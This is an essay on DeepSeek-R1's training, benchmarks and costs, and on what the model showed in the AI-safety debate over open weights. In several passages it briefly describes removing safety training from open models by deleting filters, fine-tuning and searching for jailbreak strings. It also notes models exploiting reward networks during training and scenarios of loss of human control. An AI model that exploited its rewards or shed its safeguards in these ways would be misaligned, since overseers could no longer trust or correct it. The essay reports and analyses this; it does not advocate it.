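# What DeepSeek-R1 showed in the AI safety community's dispute over open-weight models

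## What DeepSeek released in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download for free. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. R1 scored about as well on several tests of mathematics and programming as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI was then selling.

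A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. R1 has 671 billion of them. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and retrain it, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code behind it. A closed model such as o1 stays on its developer's servers, where customers send it text and get text back. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that others can retrain a public model in ways that undo its safety protections.

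People who work on AI risk disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable models. Those who favour withholding the weights argue that this keeps dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them and slows the race between developers. Their opponents argue that withholding adds little safety, because someone else will publish comparable weights anyway, and that it shuts out independent researchers and concentrates power.

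R1 quickly became evidence in that dispute. What it supports depends a good deal on how DeepSeek built it, how well it performed and what it cost.

### From V3 to R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text and has not yet had the further training that makes it an assistant. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in under two months, using 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it takes much less computation to train and run than its size suggests.

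DeepSeek then turned this base model into a reasoning model, one that writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The main tool was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the company published alongside the model and later expanded, describes a first experiment called R1-Zero. In it, the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping the usual preliminary stage where a model learns to imitate worked answers.

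The method relies on questions whose answers a computer can check. The team used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is right. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* explains that a correct solution earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. Code had to pass a set of hidden tests. The researchers added a reward for putting the working and the answer in the required format, but they did not grade the working itself. They also did not use a second neural network to judge answers on these tasks, because they had seen models learn to exploit such a network's flaws instead of solving the problem.

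For each question, the model produced 16 answers. The training algorithm, which DeepSeek calls Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the other fifteen:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four of the sixteen answers are correct, then ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen are right or all sixteen are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. Training limits each update by capping how much one answer's score can count and penalizing the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which the team refreshed every 400 steps.

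It follows that the base model has to solve some of the problems some of the time before reinforcement learning can do much with it. V3's base model could. At the start of training it got 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and after 10,400 steps R1-Zero got 77.9%. When the team tried the same approach on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, it got no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the small models fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. The researchers credit V3's pre-training data, which was rich in mathematics and code, with giving it plausible solutions to select from. (They also report that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which bears on where DeepSeek's ability came from.)

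R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model broke off a calculation and went back over its steps. The word "wait" spiked after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both scores and length to this change. The change in style may therefore be partly due to the higher limit. It seems clear that long, self-correcting reasoning emerged without anyone writing examples of it for this model, although its instructions did tell it to reason before answering.

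### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did badly on tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and built R1 in four stages.

To make a small set of starting examples, the team gave R1-Zero several thousand questions and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, first-person style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked its output. Training the base model on these examples made it better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, with an AIME score of 59.0%.

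Reinforcement learning came next, on checkable problems again, with an added reward for sticking to one language. The AIME score recovered to 74.0%.

For the third stage, the researchers used the resulting model to generate a much larger set of examples. They sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning samples. They added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them reused from V3, for a total of 804,745. They then trained the V3 base model afresh on this set, so the new model learned from text what the earlier version had learned through reinforcement learning.

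The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For the final 400, the team added general requests and rewarded the answers using neural networks trained to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept this part short because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in those networks. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely better than R1-Zero. But on AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to everyday instructions, it scored 87.6, up from R1-Zero's 24.7.

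DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to train six smaller open-weight models, four of them Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two of them Llama models from the American company Meta. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The six models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained them with two or three passes through the samples and no reinforcement learning.

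The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6% on AIME this way. When DeepSeek instead ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen base model of the same size, it reached 47.0%. At least at that size, training on a stronger model's reasoning took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning alone. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much larger but is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek claimed that this small model outdid the best closed models, but left o1 out of the comparison. The claim holds for mathematics and for contest problems from the programming site Codeforces, but not for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which the small model scored 33.8% and GPT-4o 49.9%.

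### Scores, licence and price

DeepSeek's release note (2025) described R1 as on par with o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. The company's own figures roughly support this, with exceptions.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (%) | competition mathematics, easier | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | programming problems | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
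| Codeforces (rating) | programming contests | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | fixing bugs in real software | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (%) | editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (%) | recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 leads on five of the eleven measures for which DeepSeek gives an o1 score. Most of these leads are small, while o1's lead on factual recall is large. R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME 2024, for example, amounts to less than one of the test's 30 questions. DeepSeek's researchers found o1 difficult to access from mainland China, so they took its scores from official reports instead of running it themselves. The two models' scores therefore do not come from one test under identical conditions.

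Another worry is contamination, the chance that a model has seen the test questions in training. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from V3's mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions, but its researchers acknowledge that the filter cannot catch paraphrases. V3's data runs to July 2024, some months after AIME 2024 took place.

On 24 January, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where users vote between two anonymous answers. These results do not show that R1 matched the best system in existence, since OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December.

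DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, with code for running them but not the code it had used for training, so "open weights" is a more accurate description than "open source". The release used the permissive MIT licence. According to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the licence did not restrict commercial use or require users to apply, and DeepSeek changed its terms of service to let customers train other models on R1's outputs.

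R1's weights are free to download, but DeepSeek's example instructions for running the full model assume 16 H800 chips, which is beyond most individuals. The smallest distilled models fit on an ordinary computer. Most people would use R1 through DeepSeek's app or pay for it by the token. VentureBeat listed R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1, making R1 about 27 times cheaper on both. For input that the server had already stored from an earlier request, *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* gives $0.14 against $7.50, a ratio of more than 50. These are the prices the companies charged, which may differ from what the models cost to run.

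R1 also showed users its full chain of thought, while OpenAI showed o1 users only a summary. Under the new terms, anyone could train another model on this text. The reasoning read much like a person's, with frequent use of "I" and second thoughts. DeepSeek's researchers warn that this style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and they attribute the style mainly to their own engineering.

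### What the training cost

The most widely repeated figure in January 2025 was $5.6 million, an estimate of the cost of training V3. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" counts 2.788 million hours of H800 use: 2.664 million for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for turning it into an assistant. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million. The report states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. Because the estimate assumes the 2,048 chips were rented, it doesn't include the cost of buying them. It also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

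Some people suspected that even this narrow figure was false. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that implausible. As a rough check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to a model of V3's design and estimates about 2.5 million chip hours, near the reported 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. The check relies on the company's description of the model, so it cannot rule out a false description, but it shows that the reported hours are about what such a model should need.

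On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's share price fell 17%. The usual explanation was that investors feared demand for chips would drop if a model this good could be made so cheaply. By then, the V3 cost figure had been public for a month.

DeepSeek gave no figure for the reinforcement learning until 17 September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in the journal *Nature*. The supplement breaks down the cost, again at $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours and cost $202,000. Generating the training samples cost $10,000. Training R1 used the same 512 chips for about 80 hours and cost $82,000.

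The total for training R1 from V3 is $294,000, and the training used about 5% of the chip time that V3 had taken. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. A developer without a base model as strong as V3 could not have made R1 for $294,000. The total also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used Nvidia A100 chips, and the methods it tried and abandoned, such as rewarding each step of the model's reasoning separately.

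## What people had predicted before the release

After R1 was released on 20 January 2025, people on different sides of the open-weights dispute took it as support for what they had said all along. Checking this requires finding what they wrote before the release and determining whether R1 could have proved it wrong.

### When an event tests an expectation

An event helps to decide between two views only if they gave it different odds. Suppose that in late 2024 one forecaster believes in a long lead, meaning that closed developers stay a year or more ahead of open-weight ones. Another believes in a short lead of a few months. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September. Someone asks both forecasters how likely it is that an open-weight model will roughly match o1 by the end of January 2025. The long-lead forecaster says 10% and the short-lead forecaster says 60%. (These numbers are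 only illustrative.)

When R1 arrives, the strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the odds that an observer gave the two views beforehand:

$$\frac{P(\text{short}\mid \text{R1})}{P(\text{long}\mid \text{R1})}=\frac{P(\text{R1}\mid\text{short})}{P(\text{R1}\mid\text{long})}\times\frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})}$$

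An observer who thought the two views equally likely moves from odds of 1:1 for the short lead to 6:1, or about 86%. An observer who was 90% sure of the long lead moves from 1:9 to 6:9, or 40% for the short lead. Both have responded correctly to the same event, but they still disagree about which view is more likely.

If both sides of the dispute would have given a 95% chance that users would manage to strip out R1's safety training, a successful demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 1. It should not change anyone's mind about which side is right, however alarming it looks.

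Judging how far R1 should have changed people's views requires the odds they would have given before its release, because almost anything seems predictable afterwards. Most people who wrote about open weights in 2023 and 2024 gave reasons but no probabilities, so their texts often show which way R1 should have moved them but rarely how far.

### Upstream and downstream questions

R1's release also showed that DeepSeek could make such a model and was giving it away, and these two facts bear on different expectations. The first raises the upstream question of how DeepSeek came to have the capability, and the second raises the downstream question of what the release of R1's weights and methods gave to everyone else. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. American open models could have helped DeepSeek a great deal while R1 itself helped hardly anyone, or the reverse.

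Both questions are about what would have happened without publication. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) borrows the term "counterfactual possession" from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. It means how likely someone would be to get hold of some knowledge if it weren't published. If that likelihood is high, publishing makes little difference. The upstream question is whether DeepSeek would have reached R1's level without what others had published, and the downstream question is whether R1's users would soon have had a comparable model from somewhere else.

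### Five expectations

The writings of 2023 and 2024 contain five expectations on which R1 might bear.

1. Closed developers will keep a lead of a year or more over open-weight models.
2. Western open weights are what lets others, and China in particular, catch up.
3. Keeping methods and reasoning traces secret protects them.
4. An open release near the frontier speeds up the race between developers.
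5. Users will easily remove the safety training from open weights, and serious misuse will follow.

Authors stated these predictions, though often only as possibilities. The exception is the part of the third about reasoning traces, which OpenAI's conduct implied.

### The lead of closed developers

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was about a year behind closed models, its lead researcher on the question, Ben Cottier, told TIME. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

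This measurement describes the past, and it becomes a forecast only if one assumes that the lag will continue. Some people concerned with AI risk were counting on that. Before R1, one of them wrote in a forum post that open models should ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could prepare for big risks, and that they already did. Once open models seemed about to catch up, the same person favoured requiring developers to let defenders use a new model for a set period before publishing its weights.

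Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, expected closed models' lead over open ones to grow. In *Situational Awareness*, his book-length forecast of human-level AI within a few years, published in June 2024, he wrote that the open models of the time were good but that "this will likely change fairly dramatically in the next couple years", because nearly all progress on frontier algorithms now happened inside the leading companies (quoted in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*). Two months later, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputed the assumptions behind the forecast's timing.

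This was the riskiest of the predictions about the lead. If secret algorithms were already putting the closed companies further ahead, an open model close to o1 would have been unlikely seven months later. The prediction covered "the next couple years", or until about the middle of 2026, so R1 was an early test of it. Later measurements also went against it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

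*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) urged the American government to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones, though it did not forecast the lag. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, produced the report after an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 asked for advice on open weights. NTIA called the lag the "policymaking runway". It reasoned that a restriction on open weights works best before a given capability appears in an open model, so the lag is the time a government has to see a dangerous ability in a closed model and decide what to do.

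### Western weights as a way to catch up

NTIA also gave the most detailed account of the second expectation. It noted that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, including "countries of concern". Developers there could build on an American model instead of paying to train their own, or study its architecture and training for ideas. NTIA reported that leading labs had already built models comparable to Llama 2 by following its design. Either way, these countries could get strong models without buying as many chips, which would undercut American export controls.

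NTIA said only that all of this could happen, and that it was unknown how much American open models helped such countries. The two routes need different tests. DeepSeek trained its own base model for R1, so it did not take the direct route of starting from American weights. That does not show how much it learned from other people's published designs.

The same report includes the opposite expectation among its arguments against restricting weights. NTIA wrote that the risks would persist whatever the United States did unless other countries able to build such models restricted them too, and that restrictions might even drive investment and talent abroad. This argument assumes that foreign developers could manage without American weights, whereas the worry about countries of concern assumes that those countries would gain a lot from them. A strong Chinese model built on a Chinese base model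 is more likely if the first assumption holds. NTIA did not choose between the two assumptions, and concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

### Secrecy about methods and reasoning

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that protecting the weights of current models mattered less than protecting ideas. He wrote that the labs were already developing the key methods for human-level AI, and named reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data as the next step after ordinary language models. He thought the labs' security was far too weak to keep such methods from a determined foreign intelligence service.

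He therefore thought that secrecy would protect the methods if the labs took it seriously, and that they did not. R1's reinforcement learning is the kind of method he wanted kept secret. If DeepSeek got it through a leak, R1 would support his view, but if DeepSeek's researchers worked it out themselves, even perfect security would have delayed them only briefly. The finished model looks the same in both cases, so only evidence about how DeepSeek got the method can tell them apart.

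Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, raise a separate problem because a developer can leak them simply by selling access to the model. OpenAI hid o1's full traces, which suggests it hoped to keep rivals from training on them, but it may have had other reasons, such as the risk that users would see something embarrassing.

People already understood that a model's outputs could help competitors. Seger and colleagues noted that Meta's licence forbade using Llama 2's outputs to train other large language models, and that distillation could greatly improve small models. They thought distillation spread existing abilities, while developing more advanced ones still required the talent and computing power of a large lab. They also expected licence terms to be hard to enforce against people who had downloaded a model.

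### Whether open releases speed up the race

NTIA thought American open weights might help other countries' research and so "accelerate global competition to build powerful AI-enabled national security applications". It also said there could be a race to the bottom, in which some developers use open weights without regard for safety practices.

Seger and colleagues expected open release to have a smaller effect on the frontier itself. They estimated that the computation for training a new foundation model cost $10 million to $100 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years, and noted that the most skilled researchers were concentrated in a few companies. They therefore expected advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from leading labs, while open release would mostly help people find new uses for existing models. They allowed that outside developers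 might discover techniques that the leading labs would then adopt.

People worried about AI risk disagreed about whether open-weight releases brought human-level AI closer. In a 2024 forum discussion, after Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI had published model weights, one participant thought they did not, because neither company had revealed anything very interesting about how to design or train a model. Another agreed, and guessed that any boost to hype and investment was small. Others pointed to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose users had invented many techniques for controlling and extending it. Another argument was that open weights would let far more people experiment with the software around existing models. This mattered only to people who thought human-level AI was close and mainly needed better software of that kind.

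Several participants added that open weights also helped safety research, perhaps more than they helped capabilities research. Safety researchers mostly want to examine finished models, and published weights are more useful for that than for learning how to train better models, which is what capabilities researchers want.

The argument that open-weight releases did not speed up the AI race depended on companies keeping their training methods secret. DeepSeek published its training methods along with R1's weights, so someone could consistently think that R1 sped up the race even if they had thought Llama did not. Whether R1 did so depends on what other developers were already planning, and many of them were working on reasoning models before January 2025.

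### Removing safeguards, and misuse

One half of the fifth expectation was much more widely accepted than the other. Nearly everyone agreed that users can undo the safety training of open models. Seger and colleagues describe three ways to bypass safeguards. Users can remove the filters added to a model, which with Stable Diffusion meant deleting a single line of code. They can retrain the model to do what its developer had trained it to refuse. They can also use the weights to search for strings of characters that make it comply with harmful requests. Researchers found such strings using Llama 2 and another open model, and the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

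Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) were more favourable to openness but agreed on this point. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they wrote that users can retrain an open model until its safety training no longer works, and that similar problems arise when a closed developer lets customers fine-tune its model. When people removed R1's safeguards, they confirmed a possibility that neither side had denied.

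People disagreed about whether open-weight models would cause serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring "marginal risk", or how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They thought the disagreement arose partly because researchers were studying different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

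NTIA also used marginal risk as its measure in July 2024. It found increased marginal risk in one area, the use of open image generators to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of others without their consent. Many of those generators were far smaller than the language models at issue in the dispute over R1. On most other harms, NTIA thought the evidence was too thin or the technology was changing too quickly for a firm answer.

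Seger and colleagues were concerned with extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They wrote in 2023 that existing models were arguably still below the critical threshold for the worst of these risks, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation might reach it. They cited Anthropic's view that AI could substantially help people misuse biology within "two to three years", or by 2025 or 2026. R1 came out at about the start of that period.

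In the forum discussion, too, people were often calm about existing models but alarmed about later ones. One participant didn't think misuse of public weights was a big problem yet, but thought that releasing the weights of a sufficiently advanced model would be very bad. By then, the participant argued, deliberate misuse would matter more, and someone would also run the model without whatever safeguards others relied on to prevent an AI takeover. The same participant wanted every company publishing near-frontier weights to say in advance when it would stop. Another cared little about any particular release but objected to the general policy of treating such releases as good.

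A quiet year after R1's release would prove very little to people who worried about open-weight models but thought R1 was probably still too weak to cause a catastrophe. If a worried person put the chance of a catastrophe from R1's misuse within a year at 2% and a sceptic put it at 0.1%, they would put the chance of no catastrophe at 98% and 99.9%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. A quiet year would be informative only if the worried person had thought the model capable of serious harm.

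### Whether others would hold back

People who want leading companies to withhold their weights may expect other developers to follow, but the list leaves out this sixth idea because the writers who came closest to it doubted it. Seger and colleagues warned that developers might not voluntarily adopt standards for risk assessment and model sharing. They asked governments to be ready to enforce such standards, for example through licensing, liability law and fines. NTIA likewise treated the absence of similar rules abroad as a reason why American restrictions might fail.

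DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 therefore did not refute a prediction that Seger and colleagues had made, but it made their own caveat more pressing. They addressed their advice to developers and governments in general, and it offers much less protection if only some of them follow it.

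## The view that R1 confirmed the fears about spread and acceleration

In Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek*, published on 27 January 2025, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote that many prominent people in AI took its success as confirmation of what they already believed. AI safety researchers had long feared that treating AI as a race would lead to dangerous systems, and Newton called DeepSeek "the nightmare that they have been waiting for".

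On this view, R1 confirmed two fears. One is spread, in which a capability passes to people who did not develop it. The other is acceleration, in which developers race each other harder and take less care.

### Mowshowitz's argument

The most complete case came from Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer whose newsletter covers AI in great detail. He published *On DeepSeek's r1* under the name thezvi within days of the release. He enjoyed using the model, especially for its visible reasoning, and ranked it a notch below o1. What worried him was where publishing such models would lead. His argument has four steps:

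1. Weights are permanent. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can take them back.
2. Publishing a model also publishes a version without safeguards. Mowshowitz wrote that "none of our known alignment techniques survive contact with open weights", and that making a version that obeys every request is trivial.
3. Anyone with a few million dollars can turn a strong base model into a reasoning model, so publishing the base model is much the same as publishing the reasoner.
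4. The only known defence is that today's models, including R1, are too weak to do the worst things people fear.

If models keep improving and developers keep publishing them, that defence will eventually fail.

Both sides accepted the first two steps before R1, but the claim about base models was newer. Mowshowitz abbreviated it to "B→R", meaning that if a base model B exists, many people can soon have the reasoning model R. He got an estimate from Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, that turning V3 into R1 had taken $2 million to $3 million of computing. He guessed that doing the same with Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's closed models, might cost $4 million to $6 million, or perhaps twice that.

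DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, between a seventh and a tenth of the estimate for R1, so the claim holds up better on cost than Mowshowitz supposed, at least when starting from a base model as good as V3. He also qualified the claim, noting that he was looking a year or two ahead and that DeepSeek had held back some details. One commentator he quoted pointed out that the first version of the paper had almost nothing on the tasks and graders used in the reinforcement learning.

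A developer who publishes only a base model as a compromise can't rely on tests that find it harmless, because other people can train it into a more capable reasoning model. R1, which was trained from V3's base model, solved about twice as many of the AIME problems as V3. On this argument, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it more or less released R1 to anyone who could work out the training recipe.

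Mowshowitz expected that, among everyone with access to a powerful model, some people would tell it to make money whatever the consequences. Others would use it for terrorism or cyberattacks, have it improve itself, or tell it to take over the world, in some cases for fun. He rejected the common argument that companies will know better than to publish such a model, citing DeepSeek's stated mission of building and publishing human-level AI. He did not think the release was part of a Chinese government strategy, and suspected that the government did not understand what DeepSeek was doing.

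He considered one other defence, that responsible people will have better models or more computing power than malicious people and can use them for protection. This works only if defending is not much harder than attacking and the responsible side gets a lead, uses it and keeps it indefinitely.

His concern also went beyond misuse. If everyone had very capable AI that nobody could withdraw, people and companies might have to let it make more and more decisions to keep up with competitors. Humans could lose control of the future this way without anyone intending harm. Governments would have no reasonable point at which to intervene, and might intervene at unreasonable ones.

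### Reasoning samples and ordinary hardware

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion from the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. He called this the most underrated part of the release in issue 397 of his personal newsletter, *Import AI*. The samples turned even models without major reinforcement learning, such as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, into strong reasoners.

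Clark argued that this created a problem for AI policy, because anyone who wants to control AI through chips and electricity must also control the websites and services through which people use reasoning models. Otherwise, leaked chains of thought are enough to train other models. OpenAI had made such training harder by hiding o1's chains of thought. Once R1 was available to download, Clark wrote, "all these forms of control have become moot", and capabilities worldwide had taken "a one-way ratchet forward".

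The amount of data is small. Even if each sample were 10,000 tokens long, 800,000 samples would total 8 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3's base model. Others could repeat the method even if DeepSeek never published the samples, since anyone who can run R1 can generate more.

"Moot" is too strong. Training on R1's reasoning gives another model roughly R1's abilities, usually somewhat less, and doesn't reveal the reasoning of a better model that its developer keeps closed. The model being trained also has to start from what Clark calls a "sufficiently powerful base model", and building one still takes a lot of chips. Clark's better point may be that DeepSeek also published its reinforcement learning method, so developers can produce their own reasoning samples. But DeepSeek found in its 32-billion-parameter experiment that this method works much less well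 on a weaker base model. R1 seems to have ended control over reasoning ability at about R1's level and made control above that level harder.

Clark's company sells closed models and competes with DeepSeek, so it has a commercial interest in how people see open weights. However, anyone can check his argument against DeepSeek's results without having to trust him.

Jesse Hoogland, who directs the AI safety research group Timaeus, pointed out the day after the release that a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics tests. Many proposals for governing AI assume that advanced systems need so much computing power that only a few organizations will have them. If developers can fit advanced abilities into models that run on ordinary hardware, restricting hardware will do much less to contain those abilities. Hoogland acknowledged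 that training still took industrial quantities of computing power.

Even the full R1 needed less hardware than DeepSeek had suggested in its instructions. Mowshowitz reported that the engineer Awni Hannun had run it faster than reading speed on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Hannun stored each weight in about four bits, which reduces the model's 671 billion weights to about 335 gigabytes. This compression can reduce quality somewhat. The computers are expensive, but a small organization could buy them.

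Hoogland's evidence came from mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. One person who replied to him doubted that skill on such problems would carry over to general ability. They added that this limits how developers can produce good reasoning data, but is little evidence about how easily small models can gain an ability from that data once it exists. If developers find a way to train general ability into a large model, distillation might spread that ability just as cheaply.

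### The American lead

Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. In a response to R1 that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that China seemed to have roughly caught up and that "any AI strategy that depends on a lasting U.S. lead is fragile."

Mowshowitz agreed with part of this. He thought "roughly caught up" was an exaggeration, since R1 fell short of o1 and further short of o3. But V3 and R1 had made him think that both America's lead and the lead of closed models were a lot smaller. He thought the remark about strategy was true almost by definition, because the lead might not last, and added that a strategy that depends on the lead is even more fragile without a plan to keep it.

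Hendrycks developed the point with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, in *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025), which called R1 "a dangerous inflection point" and recalled that America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. The same month, he discussed how countries should respond in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the law and security publication Lawfare. Some people had proposed a new Manhattan Project, in which the United States would race ahead to superintelligence (AI far better than the best human experts at almost everything) and then dictate terms to other countries. Hendrycks thought this no longer looked robust, because neither the United States nor China could assume it would have a substantial lead. He expected the great powers instead to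 deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to reach superintelligence first, for example by disabling the power plant that supplies a data centre.

This conclusion depends on DeepSeek having been able to build R1, so it would hold even if the company had kept the weights to itself. The atomic comparison is also about a second state acquiring a capability, while Mowshowitz and Clark were worried about everyone acquiring it, which depends on the release. Someone could accept Hendrycks's point and still think that publishing R1 did little harm, or accept Clark's and think that America was comfortably ahead.

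They also disagree about chips. Hendrycks considered the United States and China about level on models and data, and called chips the main American advantage. He wanted governments to know where AI chips are and keep them away from terrorists and other reckless groups. He thought China might cooperate, since terrorists with biological weapons would threaten both countries. Tracking chips could stop such a group from training a large model or running thousands of copies of one, but not from running a small published model on a few computers. So whether Hendrycks's plan holds up against Clark's and Hoogland's arguments depends on whether distillation will pass dangerous abilities to small models, as it did with competition mathematics.

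### Acceleration

The same people had less evidence about acceleration in January 2025. Newton worried that seeing AI as a contest with China would make companies build it less safely. He complained that DeepSeek had said nothing about AI safety, and thought some people would treat this as a reason for American companies to cut their own safety efforts. The complaint was slightly unfair, because DeepSeek did train R1 to be harmless, though Mowshowitz noticed that it did not train R1 to be honest.

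Mowshowitz believed that R1 had brought advanced AI closer, and feared that the United States was heading for "full on jingoism and racing". But reading R1's chains of thought made him tentatively doubt that more computing power alone would take the method much further. He thought R1 reasoned like an ordinary person with a great deal of information, and he would have expected signs of something beyond that if the method were about to go further.

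Warnings about China may themselves encourage the AI race. Hendrycks and Schmidt repeated President Trump's description of R1 as a wake-up call, and Newton observed that people who want America to build human-level AI first took R1 as a reason to move faster. Only developers' later behaviour can show whether they did speed up.

### Mechanism and harm

The strongest support for this view concerns how capabilities spread. R1 showed that a company outside the leading American labs could build a near-frontier reasoning model, give it away, and use it to improve other models cheaply. It didn't show that this leads to catastrophe, and Mowshowitz did not claim that it had. He guessed that R1 itself raised the risk of something catastrophic or very expensive, but that people would probably muddle through, partly because OpenAI's o3-mini, due within weeks, would give attackers another route to the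 same abilities and defenders another tool.

Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also tied the danger to what a model can do. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers think that racing to superintelligence with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. On 26 November 2025, Bourgon told the Canadian parliamentary committee on access to information, privacy and ethics that the same models that help discover drugs might help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful biological weapon, and asked whether people would want those models to be open source (Canadian House of Commons, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2025, official transcript). He said the world could become unstable and impossible to control if developers went on releasing such models openly "in perpetuity". But he saw many benefits in openness and thought developers should open-source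 every model that does not carry those risks.

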